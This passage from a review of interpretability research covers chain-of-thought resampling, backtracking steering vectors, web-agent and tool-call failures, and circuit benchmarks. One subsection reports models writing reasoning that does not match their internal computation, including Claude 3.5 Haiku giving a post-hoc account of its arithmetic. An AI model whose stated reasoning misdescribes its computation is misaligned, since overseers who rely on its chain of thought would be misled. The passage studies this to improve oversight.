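A made-up example shows why the third step matters. With $S$ in place, 80 of 100 continuations reach the answer 19 and the rest reach 20. With $S$ removed, only 50 of 100 reach 19, which gives an importance of 0.22 (using natural logarithms). But 40 of the new sentences just reword $S$, and 32 of those continuations reach 19. Filtering them out leaves 60 continuations with a really different sentence, of which 18 (30%) reach 19, and the importance rises to 0.58. Without the filter, a sentence that the model is very likely to write in some form would look unimportant.

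An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, sentences that did calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, mattered most. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less, although calculations were the most common type, at 33% of all sentences, compared with 15.5% for plans and 14% for doubts.

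The two results are compatible. Once a sentence in the reasoning commits the model to converting a number to decimal, the model will probably do the conversion even if someone deletes its first attempt. The answer still depends on the conversion.

### A wrong answer corrected midway

One of the problems asks how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three bits and the right answer is 19. The model's chain went roughly as follows:

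- It started with the answer 20, and by sentence 12 it had decided to check it.
- In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and by sentence 33 it had 419,430.
- By sentence 41 it had worked out that this number needs 19 bits.
- It then noticed the conflict with 20 and rechecked both conversions.
- In sentence 66 it explained the error: leading zeros don't count.

When the researchers resampled the chain, the expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing the model to answer immediately does not reveal this turning point, because at sentence 13 the model has only begun the calculation that will correct its answer.

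Resampling treats the model as a black box, so the researchers added two methods that examine its internals. One finds attention heads, called receiver heads, that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and very little to calculations. Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. The 16 most selective heads tended to pick out the same sentences (average correlation 0.60), but randomly chosen heads also agreed to some extent (0.45). The researchers acknowledge that a sentence's position in the chain also affects these scores.

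The other method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. In the example, blocking sentence 12 particularly affected sentence 43, which points out the conflict, and sentence 66, which resolves it. Blocking sentence 43 affected sentence 65, which returns to the conflict. Bogdan and colleagues call this a tentative circuit in the chain of thought, whose nodes are sentences and whose edges link each sentence to the earlier ones it depends on.

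The internal methods agree only loosely with resampling. The effects of blocking attention had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the resampling effects, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

This approach avoids most of the ties to tokens. It scores final answers rather than a next token, needs no matched prompts, and follows dozens of dependent steps. But it does so largely by leaving each step unexplained. The analysis identifies sentence 13 as the turning point without showing what inside the model led it to reconsider the answer 20, or how it later calculated 419,430. Bogdan and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and give no overall figure for how much of the model's reasoning their maps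 explain.

### Making a model backtrack

Other researchers have looked inside the model for what triggers a particular kind of reasoning step. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences (27.6 on average, compared with 14.4), and a larger share of those sentences backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested ideas on examples.

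To find a direction for each behaviour, the researchers had three models of the R1-Distill family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, write up to 1,000 tokens on each of 500 tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the passages. For each layer, the researchers then computed

$$u = \text{mean activation in passages with the behaviour} - \text{mean activation over the full dataset}.$$

They included the token just before each passage to capture the point where the model turns to the new behaviour. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding $u$ would change the next-token prediction. They ignored early layers, where the directions mostly reflected particular words.

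On 50 new tasks, adding the direction for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing made the models show more of that behaviour, and subtracting it made them show less. The directions for different behaviours were mostly distinct. The experiment measured the share of the text that showed each behaviour, not whether extra backtracking corrected any mistakes.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction like this only makes the model write "Wait", with the rest following from the text. They used the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, which DeepSeek made from Llama-3.1-8B. They got the strongest effect from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The resulting direction, in layer 10, didn't directly raise the scores of words such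 as "Wait". Directions from later layers did, but they produced backtracking less effectively.

The researchers also computed a direction from the original Llama model, which had no reasoning training, by running it on the reasoning model's chains of thought. This direction was similar to the one from the reasoning model (a cosine similarity of 0.74) and caused backtracking about as well when added to the reasoning model. But neither direction caused any backtracking in the original model. Llama evidently already represented something relevant, and reasoning training trained the model to backtrack in response to it.

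It is unclear what the direction represents. It was active in much of the text, whether or not the model was about to backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. It also induced backtracking only at moderate strength. Even random noise noticeably increased how often the model wrote "Wait", though much less than the direction did. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, and say the rest of the mechanism is unknown.

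Their measure of backtracking is also tied to particular words. They counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm", after checking that this agreed acceptably with the judgements of people and GPT-4o. But these words don't always mark a correction. In one chain about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, the model writes "wait" just to introduce another way of looking at the problem. The direction inside the model seems fairly abstract, but the evidence that it produces backtracking comes mostly from counting these two words.

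These studies show how to make backtracking more or less frequent. An explanation of backtracking would also have to cover how the model detects a possible error, selects an earlier step to return to, and finds an alternative. In the binary example, it would have to connect the doubt about 20 bits with the decision to convert to decimal. A direction that makes doubt more likely everywhere can't explain this connection, because it doesn't depend on what the doubt is about.

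### What reasoning training adds

If a base model (one that has not yet had reasoning training) already contains the necessary abilities, the training might mainly teach it when to use them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests this by building hybrids, in which researchers steer a base model towards the reasoning behaviours of its trained counterpart. The measure of success is the share of the gap between the two that the hybrid closes:

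$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

If the base model solved 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the recovery would be 75%.

Steering the base model captured the effect of reinforcement learning well, which suggests that models trained this way mostly learned when to use behaviours the base model already had. Steering worked less well for distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's chains of thought, and for models trained with both methods. These models seem to have learned new ways of reasoning or substantially changed the old ones.

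This fits Ward and colleagues' findings, since their model was distilled. Its base model already contained the direction, but steering the base model along it did not produce backtracking. Both steering studies and *Thought Anchors* used distilled models, which are popular for research because they are small and open. Their results may therefore apply less well to systems whose reasoning comes mainly from reinforcement learning.

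A high recovery would also leave the individual steps unexplained. If a base model can already check a sum and only needs this ability triggered at the right moment, the hybrid shows that triggering it is enough. How the base model checks the sum would still need to be explained, using the kinds of circuit analysis that work on single tokens.

### Whether the written steps are the real ones

A chain of thought would be a ready-made explanation of a model's answer if it accurately described the computation behind it. Whether the text describes that computation is a separate question from whether it influences the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 did neither, because the model gave it after answering and it didn't match the paths in the graph.

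Resampling tests whether the written reasoning influences the answer. In the binary example, sentence 13 clearly did. But Bogdan and colleagues note that earlier studies found many sentences in a chain can be deleted or rewritten with little loss of accuracy. They excluded from their own analysis everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. A model may keep writing plausible reasoning after that point, but it no longer has much effect on the result.

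*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) is more sceptical, concluding that written reasoning may often be a justification after the fact. Its experiments varied whether the prompt showed the final answer, and models' performance depended much more on seeing the answer than on the text of the reasoning. Models could write coherent reasoning towards an answer they were given, but were poor at working out the right answer from a chain of reasoning alone. However, this evidence is about behaviour and mostly comes from a single benchmark. A prompt that contains the answer is also more likely to elicit justification than an ordinary question is, and the paper accepts that its set-up differs from normal use.

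Testing whether the written reasoning accurately describes the model's computation requires evidence from inside the model. In particular, researchers would have to separate two routes by which information reaches later tokens, the words of a sentence and the activations stored with them. Replacing a sentence changes both, and blocking attention to it removes both. Neither method can distinguish a model that relies on what it wrote from one that uses the sentence's positions to store something else. A sharper test would keep the words and replace only the activations. If the later reasoning changed, the model must have been using information that the words don't contain.

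Barez and colleagues suggest a similar combination for checking written reasoning. They would change the inputs to test the model's behaviour, and use circuit discovery and activation patching to test its computation. But with circuit discovery, researchers can check one written step against one graph, as they did for 36 + 59, while a chain of 144 sentences has far too many steps to check by hand.

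Some studies have found parts of the mechanism that links written reasoning steps. Bogdan and colleagues cite work on attention heads that carry information from one step to the next, small sets of heads required for chain-of-thought reasoning, and circuits for deduction in symbolic tasks. In their view, none of this work provides a general method for finding how one sentence depends on another. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) is a more recent attempt to interpret the operations in a chain of thought mechanistically.

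### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers have built models that do part of their reasoning without text. One method, CODI, compresses a chain of thought into continuous vectors. Models of this kind feed the vector from one step directly into the next, without first turning it into a token.

Passing vectors instead of written tokens between reasoning steps removes the sentences that people could read, label or replace, so the methods of *Thought Anchors* would not apply. It also lets much more information pass between steps. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, while a vector contains thousands of numbers and could represent several possible continuations at once. Tools such as the Jacobian lens might translate some of this information into words, at least for single-token concepts.

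Models that pass vectors directly between steps, instead of tokens, could be easier to analyse in one respect. Choosing a token interrupts the calculation that the faster circuit methods rely on, because a small change in an activation either has no effect on the choice or switches it to a different token. With vectors, the calculation can in principle continue through all the steps, so one circuit could cover several of them. Researchers would still have to work out what each vector represents, without a written chain of reasoning to suggest the answer.

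Diffusion language models also depart from next-token prediction, filling in many positions of an answer at once and refining them over several rounds. Barez and colleagues point out that many current techniques don't directly carry over, because they treat the predicted next token as the sign of what a model is doing. Explaining even a one-word answer from a diffusion model may require explaining several rounds of computation.

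## An agent that names page elements that do not exist

A reasoning model writes its whole chain of thought itself, but an agent also has to respond to events outside the model. The LLM chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. A web agent, for example, clicks a link, receives the new page and decides what to do there. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, applies standard interpretability tools to one type of web agent failure, trying to use buttons and search boxes that don't exist.

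### A search box that was not on the list

The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then an action from the list, including its selector, which is the code that identifies a page element. The researchers count an action as a hallucination if it isn't on the list. In 300 episodes of up to ten steps each, the model took 2,071 actions and hallucinated 32.6% of them, although the prompt included an instruction in capital letters to use only the list.

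One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked "Shop" in the page header. In many of its other errors, it also named elements, such as Search, Explore or Find, that fitted a sensible strategy but weren't on the page.

The researchers examined the model's intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to an earlier vector to see which words score highest. In hallucinated cases, general labels such as "Search" and "Enter" scored highly in layers 21 to 27. At layer 24 the top word was often the Chinese for "search", before the English word replaced it. The model therefore seems to have represented the general idea of searching rather than a particular element of the page. This describes the error well, but it doesn't explain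 why the model's output followed that idea instead of the list on some pages and not on others.

### Predicting and correcting the error

The researchers trained probes to distinguish hallucinated from valid actions at the end of the prompt, at the start of the selector field, and at the start of the text inside that field. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random hallucinated action above a random valid one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes at the two later points did better, even in the earliest layers. Part of their advantage may come from words the model had already written, such as "TYPE" instead of "CLICK".

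They then used the probes to steer the model. If $w$ contains a probe's weights and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each number in the activation vector $h$, they computed

$$\hat{v} = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\|w/\sigma\|}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{v}.$$

The minus sign makes $\hat{v}$ point towards valid actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table gives the share of hallucinated actions that became valid, followed by the share of valid ones that became hallucinations.

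| Position and layer | α = 20 | α = 40 | α = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt, layer 18 | 36.6% / 1.5% | 41.5% / 10.8% | 29.3% / 29.5% |
| Start of selector field, layer 17 | 75.6% / 3.1% | 85.4% / 7.0% | 48.8% / 30.2% |
| Start of selector text, layer 18 | 46.3% / 10.1% | 46.3% / 19.4% | 12.2% / 57.4% |

The AUC of 0.80 and the best steering result, 85% corrected with 7% disrupted, are easy to misread together because they come from different moments. The AUC was measured at the end of the prompt, where steering corrected at most 41.5%. The 85% came from steering at the start of the selector field, after the model had written its thought and part of the action.

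The percentages are consistent with a test on about 41 hallucinated and 129 valid actions. In that case, 85% means 35 corrections, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 72% and 93%. An action counts as corrected if it is on the list, whether or not it helps with the task. For example, clicking "Careers" on the CarMax page would count if the list contained it.

The probe's direction also depended on the format of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the JSON list of actions with a numbered list and kept the tasks and selectors the same, the probes became much less accurate, and the best steering setting corrected 58.1% of hallucinations, down from 85.4%. The direction evidently captures some information that holds across both formats and some that is specific to the original.

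### No small set of components

Circuit discovery usually assumes that a few components and token positions account for a behaviour, an assumption Aghzal and colleagues call localizability. To test it, they amplified each MLP layer tenfold, one at a time, and added noise to each attention head. Changing most heads and layers had little effect. Some changes made the model produce invalid selectors, but these were unlike its natural hallucinations. For example, amplifying the MLP at layer 15 turned one valid selector into "VA R-1000000000...", while a natural hallucination reads more like "Search make, model, or keyword".

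Earlier work had suggested that models hallucinate when stored knowledge from the MLP layers outweighs what attention heads bring in from the prompt, so the researchers tried strengthening heads and weakening MLP layers together. Their best setting tripled the output of all heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. This corrected 8.9% of hallucinations and disrupted 2.4% of valid actions. Valid actions are about twice as common as hallucinations, so at these rates the intervention would correct 29 actions in every thousand and disrupt 16.

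The paper also tested which part of the prompt led the model to write "Search". Adding noise to the action list lowered the probability of that word to 0.33, compared with about 0.67 after noise in the task description. Restoring the original vector at layer 27 raised the probability by up to 0.36. But layer 27 is the model's last, and the vector there already contains a nearly finished prediction, so this result reveals little about which layers determined the word. The source also varied, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same selector before and could recover it from its history when the list was corrupted.

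The researchers found no small mechanism, but these results don't show that none exists. Tripling a whole layer's heads is a crude test that could miss a circuit that depends on specific connections between components. Steering at a single layer and position also corrected most of the errors, so much of the relevant information must pass through that point or be correctable there. The researchers accept that the steering direction has a causal role, but they don't know which components or parts of the prompt produce it.

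In a narrower search for features, the researchers applied a pretrained sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,072 features to layer 27 and examined the ten whose activity differed most between hallucinated and valid cases. These mostly promoted unrelated words. The researchers suggest that an SAE trained on ordinary text may miss concepts that matter when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal. However, they tested only one SAE, at the last layer, where features may reflect the next word more than the strategy behind it.

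### Why matched prompts are so hard to build

Patching between two prompts assumes a stable basis for comparison, which the researchers call stationarity. Web actions rarely provide one, because a valid action and a hallucinated one usually come from different sites, with different tasks, lists and histories.

The researchers tried to make matched pairs by taking a step with a valid action, deleting that action from the list and running the model again. If the model needed that entry to avoid hallucinating, it should hallucinate in the second run. It did so in only 38% of cases. In the CarMax example, a model that could no longer click "Shop" might invent a search box, but it might also click another link on the list.

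The paired runs also diverged as soon as the agent acted. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached had a word overlap of 0.52 (the share of words on either page that appeared on both). A patch between these runs would therefore transfer information about a different page along with anything related to hallucination.

The 38% might still support comparisons within a single step. Deleting an entry shifts the later token positions, but researchers could patch at the end of the prompt, as Prakash and colleagues did between unrelated stories. The results would apply only to pages where removing one option was enough to cause a hallucination, and would not cover errors that developed over several steps.

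### When the decision is made

The third assumption, temporal locality, is that a decision happens at one moment. In the web study, a probe could predict a hallucination before the model started writing, but the signal became stronger later, which is evidence against this assumption. The researchers suggest that the agent may commit to a strategy gradually, perhaps over several steps.

But the probe may predict successfully only because it detects difficult pages. If sites without a search box cause most of the errors, a probe could do well by detecting those sites rather than the agent's decision. The AUC alone can't show which of the two the probe detects. Steering at the end of the prompt does change some actions, so the probe's direction has at least some effect on them.

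Research on coding agents shows how serious this problem can be. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined programs that use part of an agent's run to predict whether it will fail to fix a software issue. These predictors reached an AUC of about 0.62. A score based only on how hard the same issue was for other models reached 0.92, without using any information from the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) applies a stricter test to probes by comparing runs of the same task, so that difficulty can't explain the result.

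*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports early signals over much longer runs. It covers 22,714 runs of two open models on real programming tasks. Probes predicted whether the current code would pass its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83, and whether later versions would pass at above-chance accuracy up to about 25 steps ahead. They also worked, somewhat less well, on a set of tasks they hadn't been trained on. This fits the idea that relevant information is present long before an action, but it is weak evidence of a plan. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the code often stayed the same for many steps, and the probes could also be relying on task difficulty. Silva and colleagues stress that the agent may not use the information the probes read.

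*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents' visible behaviour in 1,794 runs, also reports that errors typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Explaining only the final wrong edit could therefore miss the earlier mistake that led to it.

### Choosing a tool from a fixed list

The web study covers one failure in one small model. Other work has found that even leading models invent page elements, but the internal causes could differ. The researchers expect similar problems with other agents, based mainly on studies of those agents' behaviour. Experiments on tool calling, in which a model chooses a function such as `get_weather`, test that expectation more directly, and some have found more localised mechanisms.

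In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used short requests and a fixed list of 15 tools. For each tool, they averaged the model's activations at the end of two example prompts, then steered with the difference between two tools' averages. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this changed the call to the intended tool for 56–78% of pairs. Steering worked almost as well when they built the averages from paraphrased requests, such as "Is it raining in Tokyo?" for a question about the weather. It failed on near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`.

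Because the tool list was fixed, Wu and colleagues could also patch components between requests that needed different tools. The five most important heads accounted for 22% of the summed effect of all 272 heads in Gemma 3 4B, but only 6% of that of all 1,152 heads in Qwen 3 4B. How well a behaviour can be localized may therefore vary between models as well as between tasks. Wu and colleagues found components that contribute to the choice of tool, but not a complete circuit.

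*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) argues more strongly for a local cause. In 198 cases where models chose the wrong tool, the right one received the most attention 80% of the time. Increasing attention to the right tool corrected 91% of these errors, while moving its description to the top of the prompt corrected only 18%. Chen concludes that the models find the right tool but fail to use that information in their late layers. Part of the effect may be copying, though, because the extra attention also covered the tool's name. When Chen left the name out, the intervention corrected 44% of errors and turned 39% of correct choices into errors.

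This result contradicts the general claim that agents' decisions are too distributed to locate, but not necessarily the finding about web pages. Chen's intervention requires knowing the right tool in advance, and the model in that experiment had to choose from the tools provided. The web agent could invent an option that was not on its list, and several of the listed actions might have been acceptable.

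*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also supports the distinction between predicting a failure and finding its cause. Probes that read between one and 16 neurons could predict needless or missing tool calls with AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but changing those neurons had no more effect than changing control neurons. Steering along separately constructed directions, applied only when a probe predicted an error, reduced needless calls from 13.1% to 2.6% and raised correct calls when a tool was needed from 68.9% to 83.1%. Steering a web agent only when a probe predicts an error might also disrupt fewer valid actions.

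Selective steering can still do harm. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) tested it on models that had to choose between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. In one model, it produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it also turned 52 of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to into wrong ones. An average can hide this harm because most correct decisions never trigger the intervention.

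SAE features seem more useful for these decisions than the web study suggests. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) used pretrained SAEs to predict whether a model needed a tool at each step of a longer task. Probes on raw activations predicted this better, and the paper measured how removing SAE features affected the probe but not how it affected the model's own choice. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) instead trained SAEs specifically to study when a model calls a tool, and used their features to counter a bias towards unnecessary calls.

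Most of these experiments cover a single decision, so they largely avoid the changing pages and histories that made the web agent hard to study. Chen's method for choosing tools has not yet carried over to tasks with several turns. On 20 airline-booking tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced models' calls with the ones predicted from their averages, and success rates changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points.

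## How circuit explanations fare across tasks, and how researchers judge the field

Most of the studies so far explain one behaviour and test the explanation only on that behaviour. A circuit can pass such a test even if it consists of parts that the model needs for everything it does. For example, if removing certain components stops a model from adding, researchers learn little about addition unless the model can still answer a question about colours. To tell whether a circuit is specific to one task, they have to run the same method on several tasks and compare the results.

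### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this comparison for six tasks in five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the sentence about two names (IOI), multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and easy and hard school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) benchmark. They scored every task at one answer token.

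For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers estimated how much every component affected the answer and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the components (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (at least 229,376 per model).

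Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit, it equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

A low value means the task's circuit leaves out most of what mattered on any given prompt, so it can't describe how the model does the task.

Specificity concerns the damage from removing a circuit. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ when the researchers set the activations of task $B$'s circuit to zero. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

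$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

If removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowered it by 55 points on average, the gap would be only 5 points. This would mean that the addition circuit contains little that matters specifically for addition.

The researchers used two methods to estimate effects. The first, a refined form of attribution patching, averages the slope of the score over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. The second, relevance patching, replaces the slope with a signal that distributes credit for the answer layer by layer.

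| | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, attribution patching | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, attribution patching | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole heads and layers are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of neurons are the reverse. The consistency of the larger units also depends on how strict a threshold the researchers set. With attribution patching, the components that appeared in all 1,000 circuits covered, on average, only 38.5% of a prompt's circuit.

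The figure of about 4% for neurons is low but above chance, since random selection would put hardly any neurons in half the circuits. Removing this small recurring set also harmed performance on its own task far more than removing another task's set did. One reading is that a model uses a small core of neurons for most instances of a task, along with others that vary by prompt. The exception was IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This fits the account of GPT-2, in which attention heads perform most of the traced computation.

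### What overlapping circuits mean

This lack of specificity makes shared components weak evidence that a model solves two tasks in a similar way. Researchers have often drawn that conclusion from them, for example when GPT-2 Medium turned out to reuse the IOI circuit for a task about the colours of objects, with 78% of attention heads in common. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious method in common.

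MLP layers account for much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of these heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, which suggests a general role unrelated to any task. An MLP layer probably does many jobs at once, so switching off a whole layer is an imprecise test of whether a task uses a specialised part of that layer.

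For the same reason, the result does not refute the best hand-traced circuits. The IOI account describes what each group of heads attends to and passes on. Two tasks could use the same head for different information, and a test that removes the head would count this as overlap. Li and Subramani also acknowledge that reuse may be a strength, as the models might apply the same retrieval steps to many problems.

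The disagreement between the two methods is more worrying for circuit research. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical circuits score 1. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while those that attribution patching alone found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method thus affected a circuit's contents more than the choice of task did.

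The researchers also built circuits from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in one model, Gemma-2-2B. These circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. This preliminary evidence does not support the hope that features would combine the advantages of the other two kinds of unit.

### A common benchmark for methods

If different methods find different circuits, researchers need a way to compare them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) for this purpose. Its four main tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the ARC science questions. The researchers chose the first two because others had studied them extensively and the last two because others had not.

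One of the benchmark's two tracks tests methods for finding circuits. It compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right answer to the answer that fits a contrasting prompt. If $m$ is the difference between the two logits, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. Any single circuit depends on an arbitrary choice of size, so Mueller and colleagues evaluate each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Their main score is the area between the faithfulness curve and the ideal value of 1:

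$$\int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Here $k$ is the share of connections that the circuit includes, and 0 is the best possible score. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, which is roughly what a circuit would score if it reproduced nothing until it contained more than half of the connections.

Attribution patching with the averaged slope was the best method overall. In Llama-3.1 8B, it scored 0.00 on IOI and arithmetic, 0.14 on the colour questions, 0.11 on the easy science questions and 0.22 on the hard ones (lower is better). It did worse on the more realistic tasks in this model, but in Gemma-2 2B it scored 0.04 on both IOI and the easy science questions.

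These scores need careful interpretation because large circuits dominate them. A method could score about 0.01 even if its circuits with up to 1% of the connections reproduced none of the model's behaviour, as long as those with 2% or more matched the model exactly. A low score shows that a method ranks connections well, but a person would still have to work out what those connections do.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small network to do IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check methods against it. They measured how often a method ranked a connection from that circuit above one from outside it. The best method scored 81%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Patching every connection individually scored 28%, though the researchers used fewer examples for it because it takes a lot of computation. They also point out that testing connections one at a time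 can miss effects that depend on several of them together.

The benchmark still relies heavily on single tokens. Every task in the circuit track compares the scores of two possible answers, which are names, letters or short numbers. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic circuits because both models write each digit of a number as a separate token, so even the answer to 13 + 25 takes two tokens.

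### Looking for a variable instead of a circuit

The other track starts from a hypothesis about the procedure a model follows and asks where the model keeps one of its variables. For addition, the hypothesis is the schoolbook method with a carried 1. One of the examples uses these steps:

1. Give the model 17 + 25. The ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run the model on 30 + 47, where the carry is 0.
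3. Take the part of the model's activations that supposedly holds the carry in the second sum, and copy it into the run on the first.
4. If that part really holds the carry, the model should now answer 32.

The score is the share of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer. The table shows results for four variables in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The last variable comes from an additional dataset of facts about cities.

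| Variable | Directions trained for the variable | Original dimensions | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 78% | 57% | 56% | 49% |
| Position of the right answer, easy science questions | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 52% | 52% | 41% | 35% |
| Continent of a city | 69% | 64% | 64% | 52% |

Most of these variables don't correspond to any particular token. The results for the answer's position are good evidence that models represent it separately from the answer letter. For the carry, Mueller and colleagues describe only faint signs of success in Llama, and Gemma's results were at chance. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may represent it in a form that these methods can't detect. The absence of a carry variable would fit the attribution graph for 36 + 59.

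The result for SAE features attracted attention because researchers had trained the SAEs specifically to separate concepts. In Llama, the features never beat the original dimensions of the residual stream when averaged over layers, although the researchers used the same procedure to select the best units of each kind. (These dimensions are not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied.) The test favours methods for finding a variable that someone has already named. SAEs may still be useful for noticing concepts that nobody thought to look for, as with the quotations in rejected chatbot answers, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

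The successes also leave out how the model finds the right answer, which is what makes the task interesting. For the science questions, the hypothesis starts from the position of the right answer and treats finding it as a lookup. The contrasting prompts change the order of the options or the letters, so both prompts require the same knowledge. The study of answer letters in Chinchilla had the same gap. Mueller and colleagues also tested only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes.

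### Good averages and poor fits

Faithfulness is usually an average over many prompts, and an average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model scores the right name 3 points above the wrong one on each of ten prompts. A circuit with a gap of 5 points on half the prompts and 1 point on the others has the same average, so it gets a perfect faithfulness of 1 even though it is off by 2 points on every prompt. Reporting the average size of the error alongside faithfulness would reveal this. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 paper by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders as showing that standard measures of circuits can be fragile. Li and Subramani's own figures for neurons illustrate the danger, since a set of neurons that recurs across prompts can matter a great deal while covering only a small part of what the model uses on any one prompt.

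The choice of contrasting prompts also affects the result. Mueller and colleagues note that if a researcher replaces one of the two names in an IOI sentence with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, and the circuit will reflect that easier choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* gives the example of a task in which a model has to complete a later year, where the circuit can change substantially depending on whether the contrasting year ends in 01 or 00.

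A method called information flow routes avoids this problem by doing without contrasting prompts. It works backwards from the model's output and keeps a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. It needs only one run per prompt. According to the same review, it processed 50 IOI examples in about 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for the procedure that deletes connections in turn. This makes it practical for ordinary text, which has no ready-made contrasting prompts.

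In the MIB results, however, the method scored 0.18 on arithmetic in Llama but 0.84 on IOI, worse than the 0.74 of random circuits (lower is better). The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the benchmark tests every circuit by substituting activations from contrasting prompts, which favours methods that used the same kind of substitution to find their circuits. But a close resemblance between two vectors is also weaker evidence than an intervention, since a component can write information that nothing later uses.

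A less drastic approach keeps the interventions but no longer requires prompts to match position by position. In the second track of MIB, a researcher can specify "the letter of the right answer" as the place to intervene, and the software finds that token in each prompt. The same idea could make circuits position-specific, separating what a head does at the repeated name from what it does at the end of the sentence, even when sentences differ in length. Someone still has to decide which parts of two prompts play the same role, which is easy for a list of options but much harder for web pages or essays.

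### Several explanations for one behaviour

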